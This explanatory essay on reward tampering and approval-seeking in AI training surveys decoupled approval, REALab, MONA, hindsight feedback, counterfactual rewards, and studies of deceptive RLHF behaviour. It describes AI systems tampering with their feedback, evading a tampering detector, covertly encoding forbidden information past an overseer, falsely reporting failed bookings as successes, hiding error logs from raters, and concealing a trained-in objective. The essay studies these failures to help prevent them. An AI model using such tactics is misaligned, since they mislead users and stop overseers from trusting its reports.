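Uesato and colleagues were considering agents, which take a series of actions in some environment. An agent normally receives a reward after each step, and training credits an action with the rewards that come later as well. With approval feedback, an overseer instead scores how good an action is overall, including its long-term consequences. If the overseer prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$ in situation $s$, then the approval $\delta(s,a_1)$ is higher than $\delta(s,a_2)$. Training can then ignore later scores and make the most approved action more likely at each step, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later. The idea builds on the "approval-directed agents" that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014.

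The overseer's score may not reach training intact, however. An assistant might, for example, rewrite the file that stores its user's ratings. Let $k$, the query, be the action that the overseer scores, and let $s'$ be the state of the world after the agent has acted. The true approval is $\delta(s,k)$, but training receives

$$\tilde d = c\big(s',\,k,\,\delta(s,k)\big)$$

where the corruption function $c$ describes how the state of the world alters the score.

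No method can handle every possible corruption. If tampering replaces all scores with the same constant, they carry no information about which action is better. Everitt and others proved in 2017 that no agent can do well in general when the reward it observes may differ from the true one. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) notes that they also identified richer data about the reward channel as the solution. Scores for actions the agent didn't take are one kind of richer data.

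Uesato and colleagues therefore limit the problem to corruptions of the form

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

The added amount $c_{s'}$ can depend on what the agent did, since that determines $s'$, but it must be the same whichever action the overseer is scoring. A button that adds ten points to every score meets this condition.

### The algorithm and why the corruption cancels

At each step, decoupled approval for policy gradients (a standard family of training methods) works as follows:

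1. The agent observes the situation $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy, and separately draws a query $k$ from the same policy.
3. It takes action $a$, and the world moves to $s'$.
4. Training receives the possibly corrupted score $\tilde d$ for the query $k$.
5. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$.

The gradient in the last step is the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and the score and the learning rate $\alpha$ set how far the parameters move. Ordinary training from approval is the same procedure with $k = a$.

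Decoupling has a similar effect to asking the overseer about each action before the agent takes it, but lets the overseer give scores later. Asking first looks safer because the score arrives before any tampering can happen, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

The proof that the corruption cancels takes two lines. The expected adjustment, leaving out $\alpha$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

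The corruption depends only on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently, so the last term splits into a product of two averages. The second of these is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k\mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so raising all the scores equally doesn't push the policy towards any action. The average adjustment is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted scores. In ordinary training the action taken is also the action scored, so the average doesn't split, and actions that cause a large corruption get the credit for it.

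### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions. The honest action deserves a score of 1. The tampering action deserves a score of 0, but it adds 5 to the score of whichever action the overseer is rating at the time.

Under ordinary training, the tampering action scores $0 + 5 = 5$ and the honest action scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. If we decouple the two draws and the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the four combinations are equally likely. The last column shows how far each combination pushes the policy towards tampering, where a single parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of tampering.

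| Action taken | Action scored | Score received | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 + 5 = 5 | +2.5 |
| Tampering | Honest | 1 + 5 = 6 | −3.0 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |

The tampering action gets an average score of 2.5 and the honest action gets 3.5. The 1-point difference equals their difference in merit, and the average push is −0.25. If the probability of tampering is some other value $p$, both averages include the same $5p$, so the difference is still 1.

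The corruption cancels only on average, though. In the first row, training rewards tampering. If tampering added 500 points instead of 5, the average push would still be −0.25, but single pushes would reach 250 in either direction, so training would need far more samples to find the right direction.

Drawing the two actions separately isn't always enough. Uesato and colleagues also adapted the method to Q-learning, in which the agent estimates each action's score and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They tested it in a two-action world much like this one, with a corruption of 10. The policy changes during training, and whenever it favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores, although neither draw affects the other. The researchers corrected for this by making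 updates smaller for likely queries. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15% without it and none without decoupling.

By the same logic, a developer who pools ratings from several versions of a chat assistant could make flattery look better than it is. The most flattering version would supply most of the flattering replies, and its users would be in the most generous mood. Comparing each reply only with others from the same version avoids this.

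### When an action raises only its own score

With one assumption changed, the bad action still merits 0 but adds 2 to its own score whenever the overseer evaluates it, and adds nothing to the honest action's score. The bad action then scores 2 and the honest action scores 1, whichever one the agent takes. The average push is now +0.25, so training moves the policy towards the bad action. Decoupling makes no difference, because the scores would also be 2 and 1 under ordinary training. Training favours the bad action whenever the bonus to its own score exceeds the difference in merit.

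A persuasive answer belongs to this second case, because the rater has to read a chat assistant's reply to score it, and reading it influences the rater. By contrast, when an overseer scores the proposal "push the block that stores the score", nobody pushes the block, so the proposal can't affect its own evaluation. The tutor's developer could sample two replies, show one to the student and send the other to the mathematician, but the mathematician would still read praise written in a textbook's tone. If that tone adds 2 points to a tired rater's score and the merit of a correction adds only 1, the praise scores higher.

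Uesato and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for queries about the same action, violate their assumption, and that the assumption is probably too strong for many real settings. They also suggest that the method may still work when such actions are rare. To see why, suppose that the bad action in the example adds 2 to its own score only if the agent also takes it, as when an agent alters a file to favour whatever it has just done. If the agent takes the bad action with probability $p$, that action's average score is $2p$, which is below 1 when $p$ is less than a half. An agent that rarely tampers at the start would therefore learn to tamper less. That protection is missing when the scored text itself persuades the rater, because the rater reads it every time it is scored, however rarely the assistant sends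 such text to users.

Some kinds of influence in conversation fit the original assumption. If flattery puts a student in a good mood, and the student then rates every reply a point higher, the extra point cancels out. Other kinds fit badly. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers, uses the motivating example of a personal assistant that gets its user dependent on addictive games because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy. Such a user would presumably rate suggestions of more games especially highly, so the corruption would favour some queries over others.

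### Results in a simulated world

REALab is a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues designed for studying tampering. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor stores the feedback, so an agent that moves the blocks changes its own feedback. Moving one block corrupts the feedback briefly, and moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode.

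In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The agent could open the door by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
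|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector as a penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval alone, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval alone, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

In the baseline, shown in the last row, an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than we would expect by accident.

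However, most of the improvement came from switching from rewards to approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%. Decoupling cut it by another 12 points. The approval-only agent didn't seek out chances to tamper, but it did tamper when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. The comparison with standard training also somewhat overstates the benefit of the approval methods, because their scores came from a network that had already been trained on the task with secure rewards. That network had learned which actions led to apples, though it was not instructed to give tampering lower scores.

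Decoupling helped in one further experiment but made little difference in another. In 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds where the corruption fitted the assumption exactly, decoupled policy gradients earned more than 80% of the approver's own return in every world, while approval alone did so in 35%. In a second REALab task, the approver had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents then tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard training. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when opportunities to tamper lie in the agent's path and the overseer doesn't give tampering a low rating.

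### Why penalizing detected tampering failed

The detector result is a useful warning for developers, because penalising detected tampering is the obvious thing to try. The researchers trained a network on examples of tampering and normal behaviour, then used its estimated probability of tampering as a penalty. They also ended an episode whenever that estimate rose above 50%.

The detector missed none of the episodes with tampering when applied to a standard agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off. Standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so 84% isn't reliably worse than 78%, but the penalty clearly didn't solve the problem. Tampering that the detector missed still earned reward, so training reinforced it. An imperfect penalty on agreement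 has the same weakness.

Uesato and colleagues still see a place for detectors. A developer could combine decoupled approval with a penalty, so that the penalty discourages the tampering the detector catches and decoupled approval keeps training from favouring the tampering it misses. The developer could also keep the detector out of training and use it to decide whether to release the finished system. A detector used in training can mislead the developer if it works early on and fails later, because detected tampering drops whether the agent has stopped tampering or has learned to avoid detection.

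### What the overseer has to know

The theory assumes that the true approval $\delta$ is accurate, and decoupling may make accuracy harder to achieve because the overseer has to imagine the consequences of actions that the agent doesn't take. The REALab agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score. However, the researchers point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

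Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that under decoupled approval the overseer only has to avoid rewarding tampering and doesn't need to recognise it. If an assistant proposes rewriting its ratings file, the user only has to notice that this doesn't help with their work.

Shah also raised a more serious problem, which is that REALab resets after each episode and so undoes any tampering, while real tampering may be permanent. Decoupled approval stops training from reinforcing a tampering action after the agent has tried it. That is enough when each such action does little harm, but not when a single action, such as rewriting the code that computes the reward, does lasting damage.

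### Later tests of related methods

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a related method from Google DeepMind that keeps the short-sighted training and the far-sighted approval but scores the action the agent takes. They aim to prevent plans that take several steps, such as interfering with an evaluation and profiting from it later. They say the method can't solve sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can win a high score. The agent also still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its action will turn out well.

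One of their experiments shows how an independent evaluator can fail. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Ordinary training taught the model to covertly encode nationality in its rewrites, but MONA did not. They then replaced the overseer's approval with the outcome when a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, a design they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. The resemblance is loose, since the model was still scored on its own rewrite. The covert encoding returned because the trained model learned to write text that influenced the frozen copy. This failure is close to that of the persuasive answer, because the evaluator was separate from the model but still had to read what the model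 wrote.

Farquhar and colleagues provide some evidence on how accurate approval needs to be. They added noise to the approval in a small grid world where an agent could block a camera and score twice. The agent could still behave well without tampering, but only if they let it plan further ahead as the noise increased.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same grid world to test approval from classifiers trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the original results, the agent tampered 91.5% of the time under ordinary training, but with exact approval it never tampered and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never tampered either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, which could explain its poor performance. The short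 training also makes the absence of tampering weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, since the agent may not have learned how to tamper.

Even accurate scores from an independent source can reinforce an unwanted habit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones didn't. They used four outside reward models to pick the best of several answers. Given two answers with similar content, all four scored the one without the word higher. The word still became more common as the reward models chose from more answers, because the better answers tended to contain it. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer equally good, selecting answers with a reward model trained on the model's own answers no longer made the word more common.

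They engineered this link between quality and bias, and it is an open question whether the link arises in normal training. But decoupling would not remove it. If a tutor's clearest explanations were also its most flattering, a rater who cared only about clarity would still reinforce the flattery.

### Other ways to remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues compare several other designs in a grid world where an agent should collect diamonds. Its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent visits them. The agent can also alter the reward function, and a standard agent does so to earn points for both rocks and diamonds.

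One solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a later one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if its reward function would never change, it has no reason to resist correction and ends up collecting diamonds. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies a version of this approach to training by forecasting the effects of individual updates and filtering the updates accordingly.

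Another solution treats feedback as evidence about a fixed set of intentions. The agent then has an incentive to seek more informative feedback, which higher scores alone don't provide. But the designer has to specify how people's feedback relates to what they want, including when someone has tampered with it. A mistake in this specification could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction.

The design closest to the mathematician's problem uses a counterfactual reward, which is the reward function people would have arrived at if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy. For the tutor, that would mean training on the score the mathematician would have given without reading the persuasive reply. Decoupled approval is easier to add to standard training because it doesn't require predicting that score. A counterfactual reward could in principle handle persuasion, but only if the developer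 can learn how an uninfluenced rater would judge the same proof. Methods designed for conversational models are meant to find this out.

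## Separating raters from influence in language model training

A rater has to read an assistant's reply to score it, so decoupled approval can't protect the mathematician who rates the tutor. Developers can still decide who gives the rating, when, and what that person sees beforehand. These decisions matter most when users give the ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes cost a company nothing, but the users who cast them have just been talking to the model and may have accepted its account of what happened.

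### Training on users' own votes

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what a model can learn from such votes. They used simulated users, partly because exposing real people to the results could have been unethical. A language model played each user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up votes and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down votes. They trained the assistant to reply as it had in the first group and not as it had in the second, then repeated the process with the updated assistant.

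The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. It mostly behaved well at the start, but within a few rounds it had learned to win approval in harmful ways.

| Task | What the assistant learned to do | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users want support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk them out of booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
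| Undecided users ask whether to do something risky | Leave out the dangers | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Users hint at a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Harmful behaviour also increased in three models from another family, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. It sometimes spread between tasks. For example, an assistant trained only on the risky choices also began to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

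The task involving users with a harmful habit is closer to an objective failure than a channel failure, because those users wanted encouragement before the assistant had written anything. The booking task is a clearer channel failure. Users couldn't see the tool's error message, and they would not have thanked the assistant if they had known the booking didn't exist. The task with risky choices is also a clearer channel failure, because the assistant's advice made users more likely to take the risk, and those who took it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher.

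The simulation was designed to reward these tactics, since the booking tool never worked and the risky choices always turned out pleasantly. So it can't show how often real products learn them.

### How the assistant singled out susceptible users

Many people who ask for help with a harmful habit would resent being encouraged in it, so Williams and colleagues ran versions in which only some users were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded encouragement. The assistant received a short profile of each user, suggesting either that the person was gullible or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

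The ratings in the paper suggest why this paid. An assistant trained only on susceptible users averaged 8.61 with them and 1.42 with other users, while the original assistant averaged 4.30 and 6.79. Encouragement therefore gained 4.31 points with a susceptible user and lost 5.37 with anyone else. If $p$ is the probability that a user is susceptible, encouragement raises the expected rating when

$$4.31\,p > 5.37\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.55$$

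An assistant that knew nothing about its users, 2% of whom were susceptible, would do best by behaving well with all of them. To pass the 55% threshold, it would need a clue about 60 times as common among susceptible users as among others, and a profile that describes someone as gullible could easily be that informative. Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise the overall average rating from 6.74 to just 6.83, a change that a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

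The assistant also learned from weaker clues, but the researchers tested these with half the users susceptible. At that share, a clue has to be only about 1.25 times as common among susceptible users as among others to be useful. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to use this difference. In two harder versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the assistant had to rely largely on how users replied. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. These results don't show that it could find a 2% minority from such weak clues.

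### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from public safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the assistant's scores on standard tests. One test measured how often a prompt led to at least one toxic sentence in 25 attempts. The original model scored 12%, training on the harmful habits raised this to 18%, and adding safety data lowered it to 4%. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the assistant was safer than the original, although it was still encouraging harmful habits.

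The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, when a user mentioned worries about subtitles, it suggested that a whole film festival might be tiring. The filter model often let this subtler tactic through, even though it could see the error message and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. In conversations about harmful habits and political opinions, the filter removed most of the clearly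 harmful ones, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Separating the rater from the influence changes the source of reward, whereas filtering keeps the user's vote as the source and removes only what the filter flags as harmful.

### Ratings from people outside the conversation

The simplest form of separation is to have someone who took no part in the conversation rate it. For the tutoring assistant, a mathematician would read the transcript and the developer would ignore the student's vote. The student's good mood, gratitude and wish to have been right would no longer affect the score directly.

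An outside rater is also harder to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. If 2% of raters were susceptible and the model could not tell which ones from the prompt, the arithmetic above would favour good behaviour. This protection weakens when paid raters write their own prompts, because their messages give the model clues about them.

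Using outside raters does not prevent persuasion that works on most people. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the trained model misled outside raters. The tutor's textbook tone would influence the mathematician in the same way, though the first step of the sample guideline, writing a verdict before opening the reply, could reduce the effect.

Outside raters cost money and have to read users' private conversations. They may also not know what the student needed, and a developer who drops users' votes loses that information. The filtering experiment is indirect evidence of what outside raters can catch, because the filter model was also an outside judge that saw the full conversation. Its results suggest that outside raters can catch open encouragement of harm more reliably than gentle steering.

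### Ratings after the consequences are known

A student whose tutor has just called a proof excellent can only guess how an examiner will judge it, and the tutor's praise has influenced that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes delaying the rating until the rater knows what happened. Since real consequences can be slow or harmful, the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate them.

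1. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A simulator generates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user wanted.
3. The rater sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and then scores the assistant.
4. The developer trains on these scores in the usual way.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $U(s,z)$ the expected value of what follows if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. Immediate and hindsight feedback then estimate different averages:

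$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[U(s,z)]$$

Here $b(z)$ is what the user believes about the world and $w$ is the simulator's description of the world. The assistant can raise the immediate value by making $b(z)$ too optimistic, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. It can't change $w$ this way, provided the developer keeps the conversation out of that description. Even an inaccurate description can therefore help, because the assistant can't make it more optimistic. The user's state of mind $z$ still appears in both formulas because good advice should change what the user does.

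Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant and course advice. In the shopping task, the assistant could see the features of three products but the customer could not. The researchers scored the customer's result as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,600 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.625.

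With Llama-2-7B and immediate feedback from a simulated customer, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's actual result averaged −0.71. Hindsight feedback raised the result to 0.18. When the small assistant model also served as the simulator, replacing a much larger model, the result was still 0.12.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on each kind of feedback.

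| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that customers liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. Votes at the end of a chat can therefore mislead any company that relies on them.

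This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide large differences in quality, but it covers an easy case. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, each customer had one stated requirement, and a table showed whether the product met it. The training ratings came from a language model, and people tested only the finished assistants. The method may work less well where outcomes are disputed or have many causes.

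It also has a gap when users decide against acting. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they could not find out that a suitable product had been available. An assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would go uncorrected, much as the filtered booking assistant did. A developer could close this gap by telling those users what they had missed.

Deciding how long to wait is another difficulty. Suppose that each later period is worth between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ to the user, and counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the rater sees only the first $N$ periods, Liang and colleagues show that the comparison between two conversations can be wrong by at most

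$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and values between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 with no hindsight, 2.2 with 20 periods of hindsight and 0.09 with 50. Short delays can therefore allow large errors when the harm comes late.

Ideally, the student would rate the tutor's praise after handing in the proof and getting it back with the gap marked. Simulating the outcome would be easier, but the simulation has to include a test that exposes the gap. If the simulated student only tries the next twenty values of $n$, the formula gives a prime every time and the praise looks deserved. The rater also still reads the conversation, so the tutor might learn to blame a bad mark on a strict examiner.

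### Approving one step at a time

Feedback that arrives later can also reward an assistant for arranging the outcome by which people will judge it. MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues that scores each action on its own, addresses this danger. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximize its own reward plus all the rewards that follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

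MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

Suppose the tutor can either keep a student on a hard problem or switch to an easy one. The overseer scores these steps 0.6 and 0.3. In the next turn, the student rates the tutor 0.4 after struggling with the hard problem or 0.9 after solving the easy one. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two scores, for a total of 1.0 for the hard problem and 1.2 for the easy one, so the tutor learns to make the work easier. MONA uses only the overseer's scores of 0.6 and 0.3, so the tutor learns to keep the student on the hard problem.

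The same separation should help with the risky choices in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The researchers scored whole conversations, so the advice earned credit for the user's good mood afterwards. Under MONA, a rater would judge the advice before anyone knew whether the user had enjoyed the risk.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, MONA, on a programming task in which the model could influence its own evaluation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was scored on whether it passed them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the full problem. When trained with MONA on the same scores, it earned less reward in training but did better on a separate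 set of thorough tests. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting less natural.

The researchers prove that their method, MONA, removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. MONA would not stop the tutor from praising the faulty proof, because a single flattering reply can still win approval.

MONA can also make a system less capable, because an overseer may reject a good plan that they don't understand. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought it would usually be enough to monitor those systems and fix problems as they appeared.

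Farquhar and colleagues also criticise hindsight feedback. They rank sources of approval by how much each depends on outcomes, from an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task to one who waits for the real result. The more approval depends on results, the more it can reward strategies that nobody understands. They accept that hindsight targets sycophancy within a single reply, but argue that it leaves systems open to longer schemes. For example, if a student rated a tutor after an exam, the tutor might gain by steering the student towards an easier exam.

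For a tutor that answers one question at a time, hindsight seems better, since the main risk is flattery in a single reply and a marker can check the proof. The case for MONA is stronger if the tutor plans a whole course and can influence which problems the student attempts and how progress is measured.

### What an uninfluenced rater would have said

The counterfactual reward that Everitt and colleagues describe goes further, because it tries to remove the model's influence from the standard itself. The agent's objective is

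$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)\Big]$$

The agent's real actions determine the states $S_t$, but the reward function $\tilde\Theta_t$ comes from an imagined world in which the agent followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent therefore can't change its reward function by changing people's minds in the real world.

For the tutor, the harmless policy could be to acknowledge the proof and make no comment on it. A developer could approximate the method as follows:

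1. Give mathematicians a random sample of proofs without the tutor's replies and record their verdicts.
2. Train a model to predict these verdicts from the proof alone.
3. Extract the conclusion from each of the tutor's replies, such as "valid" or "invalid", and reward it for matching the predicted verdict.

The model then gets no reward for a confident tone, because no one who hears that tone judges the answer. This is close to basing the reward on the unexposed raters from the earlier diagnostic test. Like that test, it works better for proofs than for essays or career advice.

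Everitt and colleagues support the approach with causal diagrams and a small grid world, so there is much less experimental evidence for it than for hindsight feedback. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence its feedback is to learn more about what people would have wanted. Even that could cause trouble if the agent pressed people for answers. The agent must also be able to learn how people form their judgements, and people must form them in the same way in both worlds. The calculations can also require a lot of computing power.

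The method can also penalise useful influence. Suppose the tutor finds a subtle gap that the mathematician would have missed alone but would recognise once shown it. The uninfluenced verdict is "valid", so the tutor loses reward for a correct and helpful reply. Everitt and colleagues note that, more generally, the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the harmless policy. If mathematicians working alone missed 20% of the faulty proofs, a tutor that corrected every faulty proof would lose reward on that 20%.

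Developers can reduce the loss by sending disagreements to specialists with more time. This works only if disagreements are rare enough for the specialists to handle, and an AI tutor with more knowledge than its raters will produce many of them.

### When the record itself misleads

None of these separations helps if the rater sees a misleading record of the work. An assistant may now search the web, run programs and edit files before it replies, and the user often sees only the reply. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a model in this situation.

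In their setting, the model knows everything that happened, but the rater sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. Let $J$ be the true average value of the model's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it appears to the rater. With enough ratings, standard RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. The difference between the two consists of the rater's average overestimates, $E^{+}$, and average underestimates, $E^{-}$:

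$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Compare a policy that looks best to the rater with the truly best policy, which looks worse. The first has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger, which means it causes more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, because the model gains approval by making its work look better than it is. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the model does worse work to show the rater what it has done.

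One of their examples is an agent installing software. It can attempt an installation that may fail, attempt it with error messages hidden, or skip it. The rater reads a log, and an empty log could mean either a hidden failure or a skipped installation. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. These invented values show how the rater's suspicion matters: a success is worth 6, skipping 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair. If the rater thinks that an empty log means a hidden failure 30% of the time, the averages are:

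| What the agent does | True value | Value as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.1 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.8 |

Although the rater is fairly suspicious, RLHF still trains the agent to hide its errors. With these values, hiding them would stop increasing the agent's reward only if the rater blamed more than 83% of empty logs on a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version, and trained agents switched behaviour exactly at that threshold.

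Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default, and a rater who doubts that anything happened gives a low score. The agent learns to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. A tutor rated by someone this suspicious might hide a simple correction in pages of working.

Replacing the student with a mathematician does not solve this, because a mathematician who reads the same chat lacks the same information. Suppose the tutor runs a program on the student's formula, finds that it fails at $n = 40$, and reports only that the first ten values are prime. Everything in the reply is true, but an outside rater who trusts it will make the same mistake as the student.

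A developer could instead try to account for what the rater can't see when learning the reward. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the right reward. For example, if a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed messages, the developer can't learn from the ratings how much people object to the suppression. Real developers would also have to estimate the rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

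For most developers, showing raters more of what happened is probably more useful. The tutor's rater should receive the program's output along with the reply, so that the rater can find the failure at $n = 40$. If the output runs to thousands of lines, the developer can pay for complete reviews of a random sample and use cheaper, partial reviews for the rest. Lang and colleagues also suggest exploring this combination. The logs should come directly from the tools, because the tutor could also learn to make its own summary look good.

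## Auditing and retraining a model that has learned to seek approval

Fuller records, better guidelines and independent raters improve the ratings used in training, but they may not change a model that already pursues approval for its own sake. To correct this fault in the learned goal, the developer has to find out what the model is pursuing, train against that disposition, and then check whether it is gone.

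Auditing the model again after retraining is the hardest part, because a model that no longer seeks approval can give the same answers in a test as one that still does but has learned when to hide it.

### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a game to test whether auditors could identify a model's goal without knowing what to look for. They trained a model to pursue whatever reward models favour and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

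Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. It had three stages:

1. The model trained on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, for numbers with needless decimal places, or for answers that end by recommending a film.
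2. The model trained to exploit these biases in its answers. The researchers held five of them back, so it had read about those five but had never earned anything by exploiting them.
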